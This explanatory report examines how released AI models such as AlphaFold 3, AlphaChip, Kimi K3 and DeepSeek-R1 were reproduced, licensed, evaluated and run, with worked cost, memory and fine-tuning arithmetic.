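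Ten structural biologists and biochemists wrote to *Nature* in protest, and over 1,000 scientists signed the letter. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that ten predictions a day were too few to check the AlphaFold 3 paper's broad claims. Users couldn't try new drug-like molecules, although one of the paper's main claims was that the model could predict how such molecules bind. Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The writers accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had disclosed about as much as a company would put on its website and that *Nature* had published it as science.

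*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, for reasons that can include biosecurity, and then works with the authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. The letter from Wankowicz and her co-authors had already predicted that turning this pseudocode into a working program would take months. Both turned out to be right, since other teams did build working models from the paper, and the first took about four months.

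After more than 500 people had signed an open letter, the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the model for academic use within six months. DeepMind also raised the daily limit on the AlphaFold Server to 20 predictions.

### What DeepMind released in November 2024

DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and offered the weights to academic researchers who applied for them. *Nature* published an *Addendum* by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) on 27 November. The weights are not open in the usual sense, because DeepMind decides at its sole discretion who gets them. Recipients may use them only for non-commercial work, and may not fine-tune the model or train another model on its outputs.

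A university laboratory with the weights can run far more than 20 predictions a day on its own machines, which resolves the letter's complaint about scale, but it still can't adapt the model to the proteins it studies. A drug company can't use the weights for its business. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through Isomorphic.

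Isomorphic therefore keeps the commercial use of AlphaFold 3 to itself. It may also have better models by now, since it has had more than two years to build on this one. An open copy that equals AlphaFold 3 has matched what DeepMind described in May 2024, but not necessarily what Isomorphic's chemists use today.

### Chai-1, Boltz-1 and OpenFold3

The American company Chai Discovery released its version of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, in September 2024, before DeepMind released its own weights. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also produced a version within months. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November under an open licence that allows commercial use.

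A small team built Boltz-1 in four months. According to Ouyang's *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, the team had difficulty getting enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models train. Academic groups in this field usually connect only a handful, and this project needed many more, which the team got from the US Department of Energy and later from a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics. The team also needed much trial and error to learn which entries in the Protein Data Bank would cause trouble in training, because biologists had built this free public database for their own purposes.

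OpenFold took longer because it also wanted to publish the training data. DeepMind had added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions to AlphaFold 3's training set, along with many more alignments than before. OpenFold had to make its own versions of both, which came to about 100 times as much data as for its first model. It could do so partly because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's weights. Nobody outside Google could have generated the predictions without those weights or an equally good copy. The AlphaFold 3 paper was much more useful to other researchers because they already had AlphaFold 2.

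By December 2025 the project had used roughly $17 million of donated computing. AlQuraishi estimated that about $15 million of that went to producing the dataset. As with GPT-3, most of the cost came from work other than the final training run.

Training was also harder. AlphaFold 3 has to handle several kinds of molecule, and a change that improves its predictions for one can make them worse for another. AlQuraishi said the new model needed more "nursing" than the first.

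Much of the support came from drug companies, which are usually secretive but wanted a good model without depending on Google. In return they get early access to OpenFold's models and a vote on its research priorities. Understanding AI points out that $17 million split 37 ways is cheaper than licensing a commercial model. That comes to about $460,000 each, although the donated computing came from various sources, not just 37 equal payments. The companies would probably have preferred to keep the model to themselves. One OpenFold member, Apheris, is preparing a version fine-tuned on drug companies' private data, and only the companies that contribute data will get it.

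The OpenFold Consortium published a preview of the model in October 2025, 17 months after DeepMind's paper. In March 2026 it released an updated model with the training data, training code and testing scripts, all under permissive licences. Other researchers can now retrain the model, or leave out part of the data to see what difference that makes. DeepMind's licence and files don't allow them to do either with AlphaFold 3.

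The evidence that these copies match the original comes mostly from the people who made them. Ouyang reports "AlphaFold3-level accuracy" for Boltz-1 on a page published by the MIT clinic where the team worked. The consortium describes OpenFold3 as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule it tested. It also says that OpenFold3 still has trouble predicting how antibodies bind to their targets, which it calls a problem for the whole field. A company that designs antibodies could easily miss a weakness like that if it saw only an average score.

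There is some independent evidence that the open models are useful. Several scientists praised Boltz-2, which came out in June 2025, to Understanding AI's reporter, and the company SandboxAQ used OpenFold's earlier work in a model that predicts how strongly molecules bind. But such models may not stay open. Boltz has since become a company, and although it promises to keep its models open and sell services around them, it could earn more by charging for the models themselves. University researchers can face the same temptation. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that people working on how strongly drugs bind had long withheld their code because they hoped to make money from it.

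### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks, each with its own job. A block may contain a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Engineers have to decide where the macros go, because the cells and the wiring must fit around them. Signals take longer to travel between connected macros that are far apart, and the chip may be impossible to wire if too many wires have to pass through the same area.

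Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated this task as a game. Their system, which Google later named AlphaChip, lays a grid over the block and places one macro at a time, starting with the largest. At each turn, a neural network gives every permitted grid square a probability, and the program picks a square at random according to those probabilities. After the last macro, a simpler program positions the standard cells in clusters. The network then receives a score for the whole layout:

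reward = − wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst parts of the block, and density measures how tightly packed the components are. In the 2021 paper, λ and γ were both 0.01. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the network's weights so that layouts with high rewards become more likely. The proxy cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

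"Proxy" means that this score stands in for what engineers really want, such as a fast chip that uses little power. Commercial design software can estimate those properties, but it can take up to 72 hours for one layout, and the network needs tens of thousands of attempts. The proxy therefore uses shortcuts. To estimate the length of a wire, for example, it draws the smallest rectangle around all the points that the wire connects and adds the width to the height:

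length = (largest x − smallest x + 1) + (largest y − smallest y + 1)

If a wire connects points at (2, 3), (5, 7) and (4, 1), the estimate is (5 − 2 + 1) + (7 − 1 + 1) = 11 grid squares. A computer can compute this estimate very quickly for every wire, but the real wire may need a longer route.

The network can be trained from scratch on each new block, but Google's main idea was to pre-train it on other blocks so that what it learned would carry over. In the 2021 paper, the researchers pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each of five TPU blocks left out of pre-training.

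Google's researchers compared AlphaChip's layouts with layouts by the company's engineers and by an academic program called RePlAce. They wrote that AlphaChip's were "superior or comparable" to the engineers' in all key metrics. The slowest signal was less late with AlphaChip than with either alternative on all five blocks, but the total delay of all the late signals was lowest with AlphaChip on only two. On one block its total was 170 nanoseconds, against 98 for the engineers and 6.6 for RePlAce, although its layout also took up 16 per cent less area than the engineers'. Chip designers have to trade such measures off against each other, so no single number could show that AlphaChip's layouts were better overall. Google kept the details of the five blocks confidential, so outsiders couldn't examine the results more closely.

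### Code without the chips

The paper promised the code on reasonable request. In January 2022 Google published a version on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name Circuit Training. AB Open's *Google Research Releases Circuit Training* gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. But Google did not publish the 20 TPU blocks used as practice material. It also supplied two parts of the program, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, only in compiled form, which people could run but not read. The release included one example that anyone could work on, an open-source processor called Ariane.

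Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) then led an attempt to check the method. He had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary on it, and he had also helped to create RePlAce, the program it claimed to beat. His team worked out how the two compiled parts behaved and wrote open versions. They also found places where Google's code differed from the paper. For instance, the method in the paper measured how closely two components were related by counting the steps a signal takes between them, while the code used only direct connections.

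Communications of the ACM (2023) reported results Kahng presented at a chip-design conference that March. In most of the team's tests, human experts and a method called simulated annealing produced better layouts than Google's method did. Simulated annealing dates from the early 1980s and involves no training. A program starts with some layout, makes random changes, such as swapping two macros, and keeps the changes that help. At first it also keeps some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with the first decent layout it finds, but it does this less often over time.

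Kahng's team had not pre-trained the network. They wrote that it was "impossible to replicate the pre-training described in the Nature paper", because Google had released neither the 20 blocks nor the code for pre-training. Other computer scientists also criticised *Nature*. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told the magazine that he would not have published the paper without stronger evidence. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University asked why Google had not used the field's public test designs. He argued that a company can keep its own designs secret and still run its method on public ones.

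### Google's answer

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the UCSD team had not tested AlphaChip's method at all. They argued that AlphaChip loses its main advantage without pre-training, as the Go program AlphaGo would without training on any games. On Ariane, a network without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

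They also objected that Kahng's team had used too little computing. The team ran 26 programs to collect practice layouts where Google had used 512, and 8 graphics processors where Google had used 16. Some of the training curves were still improving when the team stopped. The test designs also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, which are older than those of Google's chips and create different wiring problems.

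Both sides were partly right about pre-training. Goldie and colleagues wrote that the released code had always supported it, since pre-training means running the program on several blocks. Kahng's team could therefore have pre-trained on other designs and tested whether that helped. But they could not have repeated the paper's pre-training without Google's 20 blocks, and a poor result with other blocks might only have started a new argument about whether they had chosen the right ones.

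Google's researchers also complained that the UCSD team had not sent them files they needed to repeat its tests, despite more than ten requests since February 2024. They reported that another team at Google had reproduced the original results before the code came out. That is better than no check, but the team had access to Google's private data, so its work didn't help anyone outside the company.

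*Nature* had opened an investigation in 2023. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal finished it in April 2024 and concluded that little in the paper needed correcting. It published an addendum that September instead of a correction.

### The weights, and a second test

In September 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the release of weights pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Outsiders could now start from a network trained on real, modern chips, although they still couldn't see the chips. Google also gave them instructions for pre-training and, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, recommended using their own blocks for the best results. That advice suits a large chip company, but a university or small firm may not have enough blocks to follow it.

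Kahng's team repeated its study with the new weights. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues first posted *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) before the weights existed, but rewrote it for a journal that accepted it in December 2025. This time they used 256 collecting programs and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested. They kept to 8 graphics processors, which Google's researchers had described as adequate in an earlier paper. They prepared three open designs, with between 133 and 324 macros, for each of three manufacturing processes, including a 7-nanometre one, making nine test cases.

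Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip with the released weights had the best in two, and AlphaChip trained from scratch in one. The team then ran every layout through commercial design software to see how a finished chip would perform. AlphaChip with the released weights had less total lateness (total negative slack) than simulated annealing in six of the nine cases, but simulated annealing had shorter wires in seven.

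These results for one design, BlackParrot, show how both methods could come out ahead. BlackParrot is a processor with 220 macros, and the results are for the 45-nanometre process. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Wire (metres) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, released weights | 0.970 | 1,487 | 33.2 | 21,507 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203 | 47.8 | 19,068 |
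| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,013 | 28.9 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 868 | 26.9 | 0.3 |
| Commercial program | 1.024 | 356 | 23.1 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 322 | 25.9 | Under 12 hours of work |

On this design, choosing the layout with the best proxy cost would have meant choosing the one from simulated annealing, which had the worst timing. The human expert's layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost.

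The team checked how well the proxy predicted the final results by comparing 30 layouts of another design. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layouts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The proxy's correlation was 0.40 with wire length but only 0.09 with total lateness. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by pointing out that language models also learn from an imperfect target, guessing the next word, and still become useful. That is a fair defence of training on the proxy, but not of using it to decide which of two finished layouts is better. The six wins for simulated annealing on that score are therefore weak evidence of which chip would be faster.

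AlphaChip's six wins on timing also call for caution. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one design and got total delays from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three of those runs used the same settings and random seed, yet ranged from 164 to 355. Ten runs of simulated annealing with different seeds ranged from 37 to 141. The AlphaChip runs did not use Google's weights, which may give steadier results. But with differences this large between runs, a comparison based on one layout per method could easily reverse if repeated.

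The difference in computing is much clearer. The team counted each graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, following Google's practice. For BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 8 graphics processors and 256 collecting programs for 64 hours, or (8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 = 21,507 CPU-hours. Simulated annealing used 80 processor threads for 11.2 hours, or 896 CPU-hours, about 24 times less. At the cloud prices the team gives, the AlphaChip run cost about $2,100 and the simulated annealing run $36. AlphaChip would have finished sooner on newer machines or with the standard length of training, but neither would close the gap in CPU-hours. The comparison with the commercial program is more relevant to most users. That program took 20 minutes and produced a layout with better timing and wire length.

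### Did the second test meet Google's objections?

It met most of them by adding pre-training, longer runs and a more modern process to its tests. On Google's version of Ariane, the team got a proxy cost of 0.761 with the released weights, slightly better than Google's published 0.787, so they were evidently running the program properly. Simulated annealing scored 0.750 on the same block.

The team also pre-trained a network themselves. They used seven altered copies of Ariane, made by mirroring the design or shifting its outside connections, and then tested the network on the original. Google's weights gave better results than theirs in all three manufacturing processes, most likely because Google's network had been trained on 20 different blocks and theirs on variations of one. Neither kind of pre-training saved much time on Ariane, although Google had reported a large saving.

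Pre-training did help on a much larger test block with 532 macros, which the team built from four copies of Ariane. Training from scratch failed on this block, while both pre-trained networks produced usable layouts. This supports Google's argument that the 2023 study left out something important. But simulated annealing still did slightly better than Google's weights, with a proxy cost of 0.693 against 0.707, and finished in 10 hours instead of 189.

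The testing still has two gaps. Google now recommends a newer program for positioning the standard cells, but Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the method in the 2021 paper. More importantly, nobody outside Google has published a test of AlphaChip after pre-training it as Google recommends, on a large and varied set of the user's own modern blocks. When the UCSD team tried pre-training on several versions of a larger design, the training often failed to settle on a solution. The team leaves open whether more computing would have fixed that.

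### Evidence from Google's own chips

Google's best evidence that AlphaChip works is that it uses the system itself. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of one generation of TPU, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after that, Trillium. According to The Decoder, its layouts had wires that were on average 3.2 per cent shorter than human experts' in the first of these generations and 6.2 per cent shorter in Trillium. In slides by the Google engineer Sergio Guadarrama covering 37 blocks of an earlier TPU design, AlphaChip's layouts were better than the human experts' on 26 blocks, equal on 7 and worse on 4. Google has also used AlphaChip for seven blocks of its Axion processor, and the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has said it extended the method for its own chips.

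In 2020 Google also compared AlphaChip with two commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. Its engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method made them. Against one program, AlphaChip won 13 times, lost 4 and tied 3. Against the other, it won 15 times, lost 1 and tied 4. Google can't publish the details, because the licences for such software usually forbid public comparisons.

Some critics have suggested that Google might use inferior layouts in its chips to protect the paper's reputation. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and the suggestion does seem very unlikely. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works for the company.

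Google's use of AlphaChip is weaker evidence that the method would work for anyone else. Google pre-trains the network on blocks from earlier TPUs and then applies it to the next TPU, which probably has many similar parts. It also has plenty of computing power and engineers who know the system well. AlphaChip could well help Google even if a university using the released weights could get the same results from simulated annealing with less computing power. The results from both sides fit that explanation, but confirming it would require a test on another large chip company's blocks.

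### Why only one paper led to working copies

AlphaFold 3 and AlphaChip differ most obviously in their training data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 largely on a public archive and on predictions from a model it had already released. Recreating the rest was expensive, but researchers knew how to do it and could raise the money. Google trained its AlphaChip weights on 20 confidential TPU blocks, which outside researchers couldn't have recreated even with unlimited money. The weights contain what the network learned from those blocks, but researchers can't use them to find out which blocks mattered or whether the test designs resembled the training blocks. As late as November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the 2021 results by outsiders.

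It was also much easier to tell whether a copy of AlphaFold 3 worked. A predicted structure can be compared with one measured in a laboratory, and researchers had been holding competitions on that basis for years. A team that rebuilt AlphaChip perfectly might still have had trouble proving it, because chip designers use several measures that conflict with each other, and the results depend on the manufacturing process and on expensive commercial software. Even Ariane, the two sides' favourite example, exists in several versions.

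Drug companies had no equally good alternative to AlphaFold 3 that they could legally use, and they stood to gain enough from one to help pay for it. Chip designers had less reason to spend millions on rebuilding AlphaChip, because they could already buy software that arranges a block of a chip in minutes, and it was unclear whether AlphaChip was better. Much of the work of checking AlphaChip fell to one university team.

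More openness could still settle part of the argument about AlphaChip. The UCSD team has published its scripts and a 7-nanometre version of Ariane in a standard format, and the software company Cadence has let it share the instructions for its commercial tools. Other researchers can now repeat the tests if they have a licence for the software. But they lack a varied collection of modern chip blocks to pre-train on, and the companies that own such blocks have good commercial reasons to keep them private.

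## Running, studying and changing a released model

A team that downloads a trained model avoids the kind of rebuilding OpenFold had to do. It still has to read the licence, find a machine with enough memory, get the software working and check that its copy behaves like the original. If it changes the model, it also has to maintain its own version.

### Reading the licence

Some licences let people use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. These include the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, and Apache 2.0, which covers Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Other developers add conditions, and Lambert lists several in his October 2026 lecture. Meta requires the name of any model derived from Llama 4 to include "Llama". Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let the company restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0. Courts have not tested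 many of these terms.

Terms can also change between versions. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was released under the MIT licence in June 2026. Its successor, released in August, requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold. A large company that upgraded without rereading the licence could easily miss this requirement.

Kimi K3's licence mainly affects companies that sell access to models. The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Moonshot AI exempts purely internal use, so the frozen-food plant could let its engineers use the model whatever its revenue. A hospital that offered the model to patients would lose the exemption, because patients are third parties. It would probably not need a separate agreement as long as the model only powered a feature of its own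 service, but if that service took in more than $20 million a month, it would have to display "Kimi K3" prominently on the screen. The licence also disclaims all warranties and liability, which matters if the hospital relies on the model's answers.

### How much memory a model needs

The space a model's weights take up is easy to estimate:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. They or their users can then round each parameter to fit in 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This loses some precision, since four bits can represent only 16 different values.

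| Bits per parameter | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | A model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 3.5 gigabytes |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 7 gigabytes |
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 14 gigabytes |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and applied the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model could adjust to it. At exactly 4 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per number and the estimate to 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot AI also kept some parts of the model at 16 bits. About 50 billion parameters at that precision would account for the rest, though this is a rough estimate because the 2.8 trillion figure is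 rounded.

This small difference determines which machine a buyer needs. Spheron, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips, points out that eight B200s are about 25 gigabytes short of the memory needed to load the model, although their combined 1,536 gigabytes looks like enough for 1.4 terabytes. Eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 gigabytes and can load it, but the memory left over has to hold the text that the model is working on for every user. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running language models, describes the model as barely fitting on eight B300s and gives 16 as the minimum number of B200s.

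Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, or 3.7 per cent, for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, that can work independently. For every token, a component called a router picks 16 of them, and two additional shared experts always run. The next token may need a different 16, and the router chooses them only when it reaches that token, so all 896 have to be ready.

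The unused experts could be stored on a disk, but loading them would slow the model down. At 4 bits each, the 104 billion parameters used for each token take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would need over seven seconds to load them. The parts needed every time could stay in memory, but a long answer would still take hours. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) therefore calculates the memory a buyer needs from the total number of parameters, and relates the computing for each token to the active ones. Kimi K3 needs the memory of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model but does roughly the arithmetic of a 104-billion-parameter one.

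A 7-billion-parameter model fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory at 4 or 8 bits per parameter, but hardly at 16, because the operating system needs memory too. Of the two settings that fit, 8 bits is probably better. In tests of the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family of open models, the 7-billion version lost 2.1 points of accuracy at 4 bits and no more than 0.4 at any higher setting. Two smaller models in the family lost 5.3 and 6.9 points at 4 bits, while the 32-billion one lost nothing. Compression therefore reduces accuracy most for people with the least memory.

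### Getting the model to run

New models are often released before the software for running them is stable. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, vLLM could offer only ready-made software packages, because the model depended on several unfinished components that users would have struggled to install themselves. The start-up command also lets Python code from the model's download page run on the user's machine, so a hospital's security staff should read that code first.

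The cloud company Lambda published instructions for running Kimi K3 on 16 B200 GPUs, split between two machines. Without certain settings, the machines freeze when they first have to combine their results. Lambda's version accepts only text, up to 49,152 tokens, although the model can take images and about a million tokens. In Lambda's test with 32 simultaneous requests, the average wait for the first token was 9.4 seconds, and one request in a hundred took about 80 seconds or more. Someone who tried this version might reasonably conclude that Kimi K3 was slow and limited, although most of the trouble came from the set-up.

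A mistake that produces no error message is harder to catch. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so the user's program has to send that reasoning back with each new question. A program that drops it to save space will still get answers, but they may be worse.

With some effort, Kimi K3 can run on cheaper hardware. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran it on 32 older H100 chips in July 2026 for $64 an hour. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the experts to 2.5 bits so that the model fits on eight H200s. Most people still won't have access to these machines. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats effective access to a model like Kimi K3 as starting when a user has both the weights and the means to run them.

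### When is running a model cheaper than paying a host?

Willison recorded that most hosts charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 at launch. With four input tokens for every output token, as in Lambda's test, the average price is 0.8 × $3 + 0.2 × $15 = $5.40 per million tokens.

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) gives a simple formula for the break-even volume, which divides the monthly rent for the chips by the host's price per token. It leaves out staff, who belong in the sum:

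V = (c × h + s) / p

V is the number of tokens a month at which the two options cost the same, c is the hourly rent, h is the number of hours rented, s is the monthly cost of staff and p is the host's price per token. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists B200s at $8.50 an hour each and B300s at $9.50. The table is based on a 730-hour month and one engineer at $15,000 a month. It also shows how fast the machines would have to process tokens, input and output together, to reach V.

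| | 16 B200s | 8 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per month | $99,280 | $55,480 |
| Rent and engineer | $114,280 | $70,480 |
| Break-even volume per month | 21.2 billion tokens | 13.1 billion tokens |
| Speed needed if busy all day and night | 8,050 tokens a second | 4,970 tokens a second |
| Speed needed if busy 160 hours a month | 36,700 tokens a second | 22,700 tokens a second |

Lambda measured 1,492 tokens a second on its 16 B200s. At that speed, the machines could process at most 3.9 billion tokens a month, less than a fifth of the break-even volume. A million tokens would cost about $29 if the machines ran nonstop, and $133 if they ran only 160 hours a month, roughly one office shift each working day. Renting more machines wouldn't help, because the rent would grow as fast as the output.

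Lambda's figure comes from an early version of the software with only 32 requests at a time, so a skilled operator could probably do much better. A host can serve hundreds of customers on the same machines and keep the machines busy through the night. A company that only needs the model in office hours could rent by the hour instead. For 160 hours a month, the 16 B200s and the engineer would cost $36,760, and the break-even volume would fall to 6.8 billion tokens. The machines would still have to process about 11,800 tokens a second, nearly eight times Lambda's figure.

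Discounts make hosts even harder to beat on price. According to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), hosts charge about a tenth of the normal price for input they have recently processed, and about half for work that can wait. At half price, the break-even volume for 16 B200s would double to 42 billion tokens a month. Recent price changes also favour hosts. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that average prices per token fell by 39 per cent in a month while chip rents rose, though this average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models.

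The costs are more favourable for small models. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* compared the cost of running Mixtral, an older open model, with the prices of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With idle time included, running Mixtral was cheaper only above roughly 1.5 to 2 requests a second, or at least four million a month. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that a firm answering 10 million document queries a month on one gaming graphics card would pay $290 for electricity, against $1,900 to $15,000 for a host. An engineer spending a tenth of their time on the system would add $1,500, which is nearly all of the saving over the cheapest host.

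Few small firms have 10 million queries a month. At the same rates, a clinic with 10,000 would pay a host between $1.90 and $15 a month, so it would have little financial reason to run a model itself. Published comparisons often don't show this because they assume the hardware is fully used or leave out wages. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025), for example, includes the cost of hardware and electricity but not staff, and assumes that the buyer would otherwise have paid a host for as much output as the hardware could produce.

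### Checking the copy

A team should check that its copy of a model performs like the original before testing whether the model suits the team's own patients or machines. The team can send the same few hundred questions to its local copy and to the developer's hosted version, with the same settings, and compare the scores. A large difference probably means a faulty set-up or too much compression.

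A compressed model can keep most of its average score but get noticeably worse at some tasks. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large Korean and English model whose average score over eleven tests fell by only 0.76 points, or about 1 per cent, when its developers reduced it from 8 bits to 4. It lost about 2.5 points on each of the two tests that involved the most arithmetic, and an energy company might care more about those two than the other nine. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit rounding in place, so Moonshot's version should not have this problem, but a 2.5-bit version made by somebody else needs a separate check.

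### How fine-tuning works

Suppose the frozen-food plant wants a model to sort maintenance notes by the part at fault. Its engineers collect past notes and write the right label next to each, such as "bearing" for "compressor 3 rattles on start-up". They set some of these examples aside for testing. For each of the others, the model gives a probability p to the right label, and the program calculates the error:

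loss = −ln(p)

If the model gives "bearing" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. As in pre-training, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which falls to 0.11 when the probability reaches 0.9. After the program has gone through the training examples a few times, the engineers test the model on the ones they set aside. If it does well on the training notes and badly on the others, it has memorised the training notes.

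Fine-tuning needs much less data than pre-training because pre-training has already produced most of the abilities the model needs. For example, suppose the plant installs a new compressor. If its engineers keep w at 2 in the two-number energy model, one reading of 75 megawatt-hours at 20 °C is enough to change b from 30 to 35. To fit both numbers again, they would need at least two readings at different temperatures, and preferably many more. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) showed that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a 65-billion-parameter language model into a competent assistant.

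Memory is the larger obstacle. Changing every weight commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the direction of the change, and 12 for records that keep the training stable. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would need 44.8 terabytes, which would take twenty machines with eight B300s each, not counting the space for the training examples.

Most people therefore change only a small part. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA (Hu and colleagues, 2021), freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some of the model's tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. Instead of a full correction of that size, LoRA uses two thin tables, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, whose product is the correction. Together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8 per cent as many. With the frozen weights compressed to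 4 bits, a gaming graphics card can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning can easily damage the plant's model. A model trained only on maintenance notes may get worse at other tasks and may lose some of its developer's safety training. After fine-tuning, the engineers should repeat their earlier tests as well as run the new ones.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on answers from another, usually larger model, called the teacher. The developer collects questions, such as a few thousand maths problems, and has the teacher answer each one several times. A program then removes the answers it can show to be wrong, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the rest. Anyone with the teacher's weights can also record the probability it gave to every possible next token, which teaches the student more than the finished text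 does. Most hosts reveal few or none of these probabilities.

A developer who distils a model pays mainly for the teacher model's answers. At $15 per million output tokens, 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $750, and 800,000 would cost $60,000. DeepSeek's licensing terms expressly allow people to distil its models, but DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 do not.

### DeepSeek-R1: what people built from the method and the weights

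In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, along with a paper on how it trained the model, but did not release the training data or code. Other developers used both the weights and the paper within weeks, so R1 is useful for comparing the two kinds of sharing.

The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a fairly simple kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to a maths problem, and a program gives each one a reward r, which might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

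advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer out of four is right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The method needs problems with answers that a program can check, but it doesn't need worked solutions written by people.

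Researchers could test this cheaply. A group led by Jiayi Pan at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the idea to a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their project, TinyZero, taught a 3-billion-parameter model to check and correct its own attempts for less than $30 of computing. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had also used in an experiment, and got better results than DeepSeek with a tenth of the training steps. Hu, Zhang and colleagues released their data and code, so others could repeat work that DeepSeek had only described.

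Developers used R1's weights for different projects. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and released those too. The company Unsloth compressed R1 from about 720 gigabytes to 131. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, fine-tuned R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. None of these projects required knowing how to train a reasoning model from scratch.

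DeepSeek's paper directly compares the two routes, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, the model scored 47.0 per cent after training with the described method and 72.6 per cent after fine-tuning on R1's answers. For someone who wanted a good small model in early 2025, the weights were clearly more useful than the method. But this kind of fine-tuning, called distillation, worked so well because R1 was already a strong model, and DeepSeek had needed the method to make it.

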